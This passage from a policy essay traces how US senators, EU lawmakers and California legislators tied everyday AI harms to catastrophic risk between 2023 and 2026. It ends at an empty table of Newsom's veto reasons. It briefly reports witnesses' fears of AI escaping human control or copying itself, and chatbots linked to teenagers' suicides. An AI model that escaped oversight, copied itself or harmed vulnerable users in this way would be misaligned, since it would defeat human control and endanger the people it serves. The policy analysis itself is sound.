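The witnesses on 25 July 2023 were Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and two leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Blumenthal told them that people at home kept using the word "scary". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he says that he could talk about cures for disease, but that the image of a machine out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating a pandemic virus, "rivets their attention". He used this fear to argue for a new agency that would fund countermeasures as well as write rules. Later in his statement, he said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

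This sequence link put the catastrophe first, the reverse of the order Engagious later used in its focus groups. Blumenthal's first question, however, was about the 2024 election. He seems to have thought that, although catastrophe held the public's attention, his colleagues would pay more attention to elections. As a result, three witnesses who had come to talk largely about biological weapons and loss of control spent the first round of questions on fake videos and watermarks.

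Blumenthal's impression of the public also differs from the Seismic Foundation's message test, in which existential risk came last. Both could be right, because Blumenthal was describing what people raised with him just after he had frightened many of them with a cloned voice, while Seismic surveyed a national sample.

Catastrophe did not dominate the July hearing, where senators spent much of their time on elections, privacy, musicians' royalties, Chinese competition and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT. Participants said the word "extinction" twice in July, both times in Blumenthal's opening, and once in the September 2024 hearing. These counts exclude written statements. They also understate the discussion of catastrophe, because witnesses talked about rogue AI and biological attacks as well.

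Hawley hardly used the argument that AI could escape human control. His priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and his "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He and Blumenthal still worked on the same legislation. Their coalition linked these concerns within the Senate without requiring either man to adopt the other's fear.

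### Recalls, crash tests and licences

Russell made the most detailed proposal based on an analogy with ordinary products. He wanted the government to force any AI system off the market if it broke certain rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. His reasoning went as follows:

1. The law lists things an AI system must never do.
2. A company reports any breach and withdraws the system.
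3. The system stays off the market until the company can show that the breach will not happen again.
4. Companies cannot show this without understanding how their systems work, so they have a strong financial reason to find out.

The last step mattered most to Russell. He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups working on human-level AI, far more than any government agency could spend, so he wanted a rule that would push the companies to spend their own money on safety.

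Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, replied that consumers often ignore recalls. That matters less for a chatbot than for a car, because the maker can switch a chatbot off for everyone. The bigger problem is that a recall comes after a failure. This makes it a poor remedy for a pandemic, though a reasonable one for defamation, where the first victim can be compensated.

Amodei wanted to rely mainly on tests before release. He compared future AI models to cars and aircraft, which are useful but lethal if badly designed. He thought recalls were still necessary because a dangerous system would eventually pass the tests. He also gave the best practical argument for addressing all the risks together. Misinformation, biological weapons and self-copying AI would each need different tests, but one testing regime could start with a single harm and add the others later. An agency created because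 of deepfakes could then take on catastrophic risk without Congress having to start again.

The agency's tests for the two kinds of harm would have less in common than this suggests. Anthropic's study of biological risk took six months and the help of biosecurity specialists, whose skills would be little use in checking for misinformation. Amodei also admitted that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. Crash testers already know what they are testing for, whereas he was asking for a law under which the tests would change as people learned what to look for.

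Blumenthal also used a looser form of the car analogy. He wanted public money for AI's equivalent of air bags and seat belts, though he called the comparison imperfect. In May, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had pointed out that someone hurt by a badly made ladder could sue the maker, and that nobody could build a nuclear power plant without a licence. Altman agreed that an agency should license powerful AI. Montgomery did not want a new agency, and IBM preferred rules for particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. That approach suits a hiring program, whose use is known, better than a frontier model that people can use for almost anything.

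### Social media as a warning against delay

Senators most often made the link by comparing AI with social media. Blumenthal said in May that Congress had faced the same choice over social media, failed to act, and left children exposed to predators and toxic content. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who then chaired the full committee, made a similar point about Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Graham described a mother who complains three times about an app that people are using to bully her child. Nobody responds, the child dies by suicide, and the mother cannot sue. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, expected the consequences of regulating AI late to exceed those of social media "by orders of magnitude".

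This analogy uses the harm done by an older technology, social media, as evidence about Congress. It draws on a past mistake rather than a safeguard. Advocates don't have to show that a chatbot behaves like Instagram, or that either resembles a superintelligence, because the lesson is only that waiting caused harm. The analogy appealed to both parties for the same reason. But it supports acting early without indicating what to do. Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that AI was "not social media" and needed a different response.

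Russell drew a more ambitious conclusion from the same history at the July hearing. He said that companies had trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms had learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. He called this an example of the King Midas problem of a badly chosen goal. This is a closer evidence link than a Tesla crash, since the software pursued a goal in a way nobody had requested. It still does not show a machine resisting correction, because the companies could have changed the goal.

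### Toner and Mitchell

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) reproduces the September 2024 hearing, which brought together people who had worked inside AI companies or overseen them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had served on OpenAI's board until the end of 2023. Margaret Mitchell had studied the ethics of AI at Google and by then worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. She also co-wrote the paper on the dangers of language models that the pause letter cited in its first footnote.

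| | Toner | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Companies may soon build AI as capable as people, which could at worst mean extinction | Companies train models on data they have not examined, with too little attention to bias, consent or payment |
| View of human-level AI | Many people in the leading companies consider it a serious goal, and some think it could be one to three years away | She does not know what "human-level" means for an AI system and would rather build systems for specific tasks |
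| What goes wrong inside companies | Safety procedures give way to launch dates. Microsoft released GPT-4 to users in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI | Safety staff are left out of important decisions and find promotion harder, because nobody can prove that they prevented a disaster |
| What government should do | Require transparency, fund research on testing, support outside audits, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and clarify liability | Fund research on how data affect a model's behaviour, require documentation and checks before development, and protect whistleblowers |

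The witnesses largely agreed about the companies, though they disagreed about the danger. Toner had chosen measures that would help with current harms and also be useful if very powerful systems arrived soon. Mitchell compared training a model to baking without a recipe, because developers do not know which ingredients produce which result. She raised this mainly out of concern about bias, but it is an equal problem for anyone trying to learn whether a model might help build a weapon.

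Mitchell, who testified about present harms, preferred task-specific systems. This went further than anything on Toner's list, though no proposal before the committee called for companies to do it. If they did, they would stop trying to build the general system that Toner feared, which would remove much of the frontier risk.

Another witness, David Evan Harris, made the clearest coalition argument of the three hearings. He had worked on elections and responsible AI at Meta, and his concerns were bias, deepfakes and harm to children. At Russell's invitation, he had also attended conferences full of computer scientists trying to prevent AI from wiping out humanity. When they discussed policy, he found "almost no disagreement". Both groups wanted liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-generated content.

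This is one person's impression, and agreement on four words may not last once someone drafts a bill. Labels that help voters recognise fake videos would do little to stop a model escaping control. People worried about extinction might license only the few companies that train frontier models, whereas those worried about discrimination would want to cover a much larger number of ordinary firms.

Harris and Mitchell also disagreed at the same hearing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and their disagreement did not follow the division between the two camps. Harris opposed any exemption for these models because their makers can never take them back. He said Hugging Face still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on a dataset that contained child sexual abuse images. Mitchell, speaking for herself rather than her employer, said she had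 not known this and would follow up. She thought openness was a matter of degree and that hosts could restrict access to riskier models.

Blumenthal had moved from near-term harm to catastrophe on the same subject in July 2023. He mentioned people who had adapted Stable Diffusion to make sexual images without consent, then asked about dangerous models in general. Bengio replied by quoting his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs. The comparison is dramatic, but the link between the two dangers is sound, because a developer can no longer correct a model once people have copies of it, whether it makes abusive images or gives instructions for a weapon. Few other examples in the transcripts connect the two dangers by a shared cause.

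In 2024 Blumenthal used present harms more loosely as evidence of future risk. He described fake nude images of schoolchildren and voice-cloning fraud against the elderly, and called them "a preview into the world that we will see expanding and deepening" without enforceable rules. He then turned to machines as intelligent as people. More powerful tools may well worsen fraud, but fraud by people is little evidence that machines will act on their own. By the end of the session he had come to agree with Harris that it did not matter much when human-level AI arrived, since the abuses already justified a law.

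John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked what good a licence would do. He told the panel that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about" and added that he often didn't either.

### The parents' hearing

By September 2025 the Republicans controlled the Senate, and Hawley chaired a different Judiciary subcommittee, on crime. On 16 September it heard from Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia. Raine's son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died in February 2024, after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Both families had sued. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had harmed himself and survived.

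The parents argued that companies had designed chatbots to keep teenagers talking and had released them without adequate protection. These products were already on the market, so the seriousness of the complaint does not depend on forecasts about more capable systems.

Raine touched on the larger danger indirectly. Altman had defended releasing AI systems to the public while the stakes were "relatively low", so that companies could learn from the results before the technology became more powerful. Raine asked for whom the stakes had been low. Altman's reasoning links the two kinds of danger, because it treats today's mistakes as practice for avoiding worse ones. As Raine's question brings out, concern about future systems can make a company more willing to accept harm from present ones, even if that concern doesn't draw public attention away from the harm. The distraction hypothesis usually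 leaves out this effect.

Jane Doe said Character.AI had tried to force her complaint into private arbitration, relying on terms her son had accepted as a minor, and to limit its liability to $100. Graham, Hawley and Blumenthal had all called for a right to sue in 2023, one of the few specific demands they shared. The right to sue came up again at a hearing about cars five months after her testimony.

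### The car hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars on 4 February 2026. Its announcement, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), presented the subject as a race with China and blamed a patchwork of state laws for slowing adoption. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, wanted a single national framework in the next surface transportation bill, which authorises federal spending on roads and transit.

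Cruz cited road deaths to argue for more automation. Almost 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, many of them because a driver was drunk or distracted, and software doesn't get drunk or distracted. He called Congress's inaction unsafe. In *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), a transcript of the session, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that across 127 million driverless miles, the company's cars had been ten times less likely than human drivers in the same places to be in a crash causing serious injury or worse. The figure comes from Waymo, but it includes a comparison with human drivers, which many critics of self-driving cars had left out in 2023.

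Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke about victims such as Jeffrey Nissen, a motorcyclist from her state who died in April 2024 when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise that he had stopped. She also said that NHTSA had lost a quarter of its staff, that its automation office had at one point employed four people, and that the agency had opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. These figures weaken the case for any plan that relies on recalls, including Russell's, because an agency has to investigate before it can order one.

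She then turned to liability. "I'm not going to sign a binding arbitration agreement with Waymo," she said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*. Such agreements are common in software, where they might settle a dispute over a game, but in a driverless taxi they could keep an injured passenger out of court. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, answered that because companies were asking the public to trust them, they should explain why their cars were safe, and well-staffed officials should question those explanations. In his written *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* after the hearing, Smith (2026) called the age of the automobile itself an "enormous social experiment".

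Catastrophic risk did not come up in the opening statements of Cruz, Cantwell, Tesla or Waymo, or in the transcript's list of twelve questions from the session, which covered topics such as jobs, supply chains, drunk driving, wheelchair access and who pays when a robotaxi's software causes a crash. The closest topic was cybersecurity, which senators of both parties wanted reassurance about, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. O'Dowd had warned that hackers might turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons, but the senators' interest in cybersecurity does not show that they were thinking about mass death.

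Cantwell did connect cars with AI in general, through pre-emption. She said the Senate was facing the same issue in AI, and that any such law would need "real teeth". Smith had read many draft pre-emption clauses for cars and found the intended effect unclear in every one. Both were discussing which government should make the rules, and neither suggested that a crash foreshadowed anything worse.

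Like catastrophic risk in 2023, competition with China gave senators a large future danger and a reason to hurry, but this time the reason favored faster deployment. Peña warned that if Chinese companies won, they would set the technical standards for the rest of the world. Toner had answered a version of this argument in 2024, when she told Hawley that competition with China had become an "all-purpose excuse" not to regulate, even though China regulated its own AI industry quite heavily.

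### One framework, then separate bills

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework for an AI law in September 2023. It combined a licensing system for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, rules on disclosure and watermarking, and liability for companies whose products violated privacy or civil rights or caused other harm. This was the fullest form of linking everyday and catastrophic harms by statute, since the same law would have covered both a fake image of a schoolchild and a model that could help make a weapon.

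A year later the framework was still an outline. Blumenthal told the 2024 hearing that he hoped to have the text "very, very shortly", and Harris, who praised the framework warmly, said he was looking forward to the details. No bill containing the whole framework followed before that Congress ended in January 2025. In the next Congress, the senators who wrote it and their colleagues introduced its main ideas separately.

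| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, June 2023 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Let people sue over harm from generative AI without facing a Section 230 defence | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Framework for an AI law, September 2023 | Blumenthal, Hawley | License high-risk developers, create an oversight body and make companies liable | Never became a single bill |
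| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Durbin, Hawley | Treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over defective design or a failure to warn | Apparently not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Make developers of the most advanced models submit them to a federal testing programme | Apparently not law |
| GUARD Act, October 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human | Apparently not law |

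The 2025 bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. By the autumn of 2026, members were already promoting new proposals on frontier models.

Separating the ideas allowed a senator who wanted to protect teenagers from chatbots to support the GUARD Act without deciding whether a machine might escape human control. It also put the evaluation bill at a disadvantage, because that bill was no longer linked to the proposal that grieving parents supported. The separation was incomplete. The evaluation bill was mainly about dangers such as loss of control and weapons, but under it the testing programme was also to consider threats to civil liberties and the labour market.

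Product liability remained the easiest idea to apply to both everyday harms and catastrophic risk, though it works much better for everyday harms. A company that expects to pay damages for a teenager's death has a reason to prevent the next one. It has less reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed its assets, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay, and nobody could sue after human extinction. This is a good argument for testing as well as liability, but the three separate bills made it harder to see.

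### Attention without a statute

One reading of this history is that linking everyday AI harms to catastrophic risk won senators' attention but could not produce a law. Thirteen senators came to the May 2023 hearing, and Durbin called it historic that large companies were pleading for regulation. But much of this interest was due to ChatGPT. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness. Only five senators attended the July hearing, where witnesses spoke much more directly about catastrophe, although Blumenthal noted many members were travelling that day.

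There is also little sign that warnings of catastrophe made the near-term complaints less credible. In the full transcripts of the July 2023 and September 2024 hearings, no senator accuses a witness of using extinction to distract from present harm, and none rejects a proposal on deepfakes or children because the witness also feared something worse. However, senators who disliked the subject could ask about something else, and they often did.

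The other reading is that Congress passes little technology law whatever the argument. Durbin came close to this view in May 2023, when he said the Senate was designed to "slow things down" and not to keep pace with innovation. Bills that had nothing to do with catastrophe also stalled, which supports this reading. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which deals with social media's harm to children, by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. Klobuchar told the 2024 hearing that two bipartisan bills on AI in elections had cleared her committee but stalled because the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, objected. Eighteen or nineteen states, including Texas, had already passed their own laws.

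The 2025 bills provide a rough test of the two readings. If combining the dangers had been the main obstacle, separating them should have allowed at least the bill on children's chatbots to become law, since it had a sympathetic cause and sponsors from both parties. More than a year later, it apparently had not. This is only weak evidence for the second reading, because a year is not long for Congress and the bills also faced industry lobbying.

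An important exception is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 after the House passed it 409 to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. So Congress can legislate on a near-term harm from AI when the offence is specific, the victims are easy to identify and the remedy needs no new agency.

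Those who linked everyday harms to catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024 asked for much more, including licences, an oversight body and tests that scientists had yet to invent. Senators might have resisted those remedies even if every witness had talked only about fraud and bias. Evidence against the link itself would require Congress to have rejected a modest bill that mentioned catastrophe and passed a similar one that did not, and these hearings provide no such comparison.

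## The European Union's AI Act as one law for both kinds of risk

Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their framework into a single bill, but the European Union (EU) passed one law covering both kinds of danger. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies to faulty diagnostic software and to models that might escape human control. Lawmakers wrote the rules for each at different times and for different reasons, and in 2026 they postponed only the rules that cover uses such as diagnostic software.

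### How a product becomes high-risk

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classed AI systems as unacceptable, high or limited risk, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Its method came from European product-safety law, which requires companies to show that products such as lifts and toys meet safety requirements before selling them.

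A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use can be listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. It can also qualify under the European Commission's *Article 6* if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the first condition with household gas appliances. Software that makes the flame burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault could at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

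Under *Article 16* and the requirements it refers to, the maker of a high-risk system must:

1. assess and reduce the risks, check the training data and make sure that people can oversee the system;
2. write technical documentation, keep logs and run a quality-management system;
3. complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the legal requirements, before selling it;
4. sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark found on European products;
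5. correct or withdraw the system if it turns out not to comply.

National market-surveillance authorities enforce these duties and can order a product off the market. For most uses in Annex III, though, the company does the conformity assessment itself, without an independent assessor.

### What a model developer must do

Classifying AI by its use works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. The Act therefore gives model developers separate duties. All developers must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

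Developers of models with "systemic risk" must do more. They have to notify the Commission, test the model by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. These duties appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. (The Future of Life Institute runs that website.)

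The legal definition of systemic risk covers large effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the products built on a model. It sets no number of deaths or amount of damage. The number in the law measures computing instead. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model presumably has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

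training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it or change the threshold.

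The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and better training methods let developers achieve more with less of it. The threshold is a worse guide to near-term harm. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that senators heard about in 2024, took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations, yet people used models of that kind to make sexual images without consent.

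### Who wanted the models included

Efforts to cover general-purpose AI in the Act began before the extinction warnings of 2023. France drafted duties for it in 2022, while chairing the Council, where member governments negotiate EU laws. The Council adopted a version of these duties on 6 December that year, six days after ChatGPT's release.

The European Parliament went further in June 2023, when it voted for binding duties on every "foundation model", then the usual term for a general-purpose model. Its text covered risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Some members had also listened to the warnings of catastrophe. In April, twelve members working on the Act had replied publicly to the pause letter. They called parts of it alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules designed for foundation models.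 In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read Parliament the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction.

Campaigners who disagreed about extinction risk both wanted the EU to regulate general-purpose AI models themselves. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, published a brief that made the same demand, citing harm such models had already caused. Its signatories included Timnit Gebru, as well as Alex Hanna, who disagreed deeply with the Future of Life Institute about extinction.

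Opponents' main argument was about competitiveness. In November 2023 France, which had changed its position, joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and feared that Europe would fall behind its rivals. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, argued that the Act had begun as a product-safety law and should remain one. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents TIME published in 2023.

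The three governments did not dispute that the dangers existed. On 30 October, as members of the G7 group of rich democracies, they had endorsed a voluntary code for AI developers that listed these dangers. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, repeats that list almost word for word. It lists weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves alongside bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. It also includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the declaration that governments signed at the British summit on 1 November.

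The matching words are strong evidence that international talks about advanced AI shaped the Act's text, but weaker evidence that the talks are the reason it includes the duties, since Parliament and the Council both already wanted some rules. Negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December 2023 by making the duties binding and reserving the heaviest ones for models with systemic risk.

The link between the two kinds of risk weakened as officials and experts worked out the details. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. The code requires them to always examine four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bias is not among the four, though developers must also consider other systemic risks. People who supported the duties on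 models because they were concerned about discrimination therefore got less from them than people who were worried about a catastrophe.

### What happened to cars

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, although the Act lists vehicle-approval law among the product laws it builds on. Only products in Section A of that list, Annex I, face the duties directly, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) shows "motor vehicles and their trailers" in Section B. For Section B products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* applies only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the Act's final articles. These provisions include none of the five steps above.

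Under Article 2, the high-risk duties will not apply directly to vehicle safety components, but even people in the industry can miss this. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a briefing by a European transport-technology partnership, gives these components as an example of what the duties will cover in August 2028.

For cars, *Article 107* and *Article 109* of the Act amend two vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes future rules on AI safety components. This is weaker than requiring carmakers to meet the requirements, and it has no deadline. In the Act's preamble, the European Union explains that it wanted to respect each sector's technical features and avoid interfering with the authorities already in charge.

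The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) already requires official approval before a new type of vehicle goes on sale, whereas American carmakers certify their own cars. Since 2022 the EU has also had specific approval rules for fully automated vehicles. These rules are much closer to the test before sale that Julia Angwin wanted in the United States, and they are a reasonable ground for not adding a second set of inspectors.

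Still, the boundary is odd. The full duties will apply to software that protects a traffic-control system, because Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but they will not apply to software that decides whether a Tesla stops at the light. The model duties won't apply either, because a system trained only to drive is not general enough to count as a general-purpose model. A crash like the one in Key Largo would fall to vehicle law and the courts, even though the same Act regulates models that might escape control.

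Cars were already in Section B in the Commission's April 2021 proposal, two years before the pause letter, so talk of extinction did not cause this.

### One half delayed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once technical standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to Foxxelabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines*, a compliance article. Negotiators failed to reach a deal in late April 2026 because they disagreed about Annex I, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported, but reached one on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun, according to Lewis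 Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendments | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
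| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | In force |

The delay will have effects after 2028. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The delay gives companies more time to bring systems under this exception. Model developers had a shorter grace period, since models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

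The amendments also moved machinery into Section B with cars. The substitute rules for machinery are firmer, because the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained wider powers over products that companies build on their own models.

### Distraction, standards or lobbying

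Rules for the most advanced models began on time, while those for hiring software and medical devices were delayed by a year or more. This looks like what the distraction hypothesis predicts, but lawmakers had always scheduled the model rules to start earlier, and the first rules to take effect were bans on practices that harm people now.

Late standards better explain the delay. A technical standard turns a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into something a company can measure, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Many governments were also late to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The duties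 for AI models could begin without standards because developers could follow the code of practice.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the model duties. They got a delay only for the high-risk duties. Lobbying alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, although the model duties were a month away when they asked, which left little time to change the law.

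The missing standards don't explain all of the amendments. They were a reason to wait, but not to move machinery out of the main regime or tighten the definition of a safety component. Lawmakers defended those changes as ways to reduce overlap and help innovation. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, presented the deal as a loosening of duties for industry. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Both descriptions are partly true, since the amendments changed the dates more than the duties.

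Work on frontier models could still have distracted the Commission from high-risk systems, since it had to support both parts of the Act. Its guidelines on high-risk systems were due by 2 February 2026, but it published only drafts, in May. If records showed that it had moved staff from those guidelines to frontier models, critics would have the kind of example of distraction that was missing from the 2023 dispute. But the code of practice for general-purpose AI was late too, and the standards bodies and national governments that lawmakers blamed for the delays had little to do with frontier models.

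The new ban on sexual images is also evidence that lawmakers had not lost interest in present harm in general. They added it during the same negotiations, and it took effect about a year after the Commission proposed the amendments. It covers tools made to produce such images, as well as general tools that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards, regardless of how much computing power was used in training. Like the American Take It Down Act, the ban targets a specific abuse, so lawmakers did not have to wait for a standards body to define accuracy.

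## California's move from one catastrophic-risk bill to separate laws

California has dealt with everyday AI harms and catastrophic risk in separate bills, whereas the EU covered both in one law. In 2024 the state legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which covered only catastrophic risk, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law on the same subject, and SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. He vetoed Assembly Bill (AB) 1064, which would have kept many chatbots away from children. Because the same governor decided on all four bills within thirteen months, they are easier to compare than laws from different places.

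### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for models larger than any then in use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
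- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harm to public safety of similar severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", but one suicide linked to a chatbot would have been far outside the definition. Developers would have had to:

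1. secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before training began;
2. test whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep it off the market if an unreasonable risk remained;
3. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
4. report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill also included whistleblower protections, a Board of Frontier Models and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

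The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice and an economic-policy group. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

*SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, backed the bill but identified a flaw. The original developer would have remained responsible for an altered copy of its model until someone else had retrained that copy with 3 × 10^25 operations. Much less retraining can change how a model behaves. OpenAI had reported changes after retraining on roughly 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures suggest that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion, 65 million times as many. A company that released an open model might therefore have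 been held responsible for behaviour that a stranger had added with little retraining.

### The objection that it ignored present harm

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener about the bill. She said it was heavily skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The committee's Democrats later noted that seven other California members of the House had joined her in a letter about the bill.

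Industry groups made the same complaint more bluntly. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and urged lawmakers to address real-life harms.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) said he was trying to prevent disasters such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on the power grid, regardless of what anyone thought of "Terminator" scenarios. He also said that California usually considers proposals one by one, and he listed nine other bills on subjects such as deepfakes and election deception. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those bills too. A defence of SB 1047 in The Nation (2024) agreed that California should also address the other risks.

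Wiener's list of bills is a strong reply to the distraction hypothesis, since Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month he vetoed SB 1047. At least one bill on the list failed that year, a bill on discrimination by automated decision tools, but Lofgren named no bill that had lost time or votes to SB 1047.

Wiener's other answer was less complete, because the bill's supporters had also talked about extinction. The Assembly committee's analysis opened with a letter from AI company employees that listed dangers ranging from inequality and misinformation to human extinction. This argument for the bill linked everyday harms to catastrophic ones, though the bill covered only the catastrophic ones. Lofgren had misdescribed what the bill regulated, but she was answering a claim people had made in support of it.

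### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The table paraphrases all 34 sentences of the message, grouped by subject, from Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

| Sentences | What Newsom wrote | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
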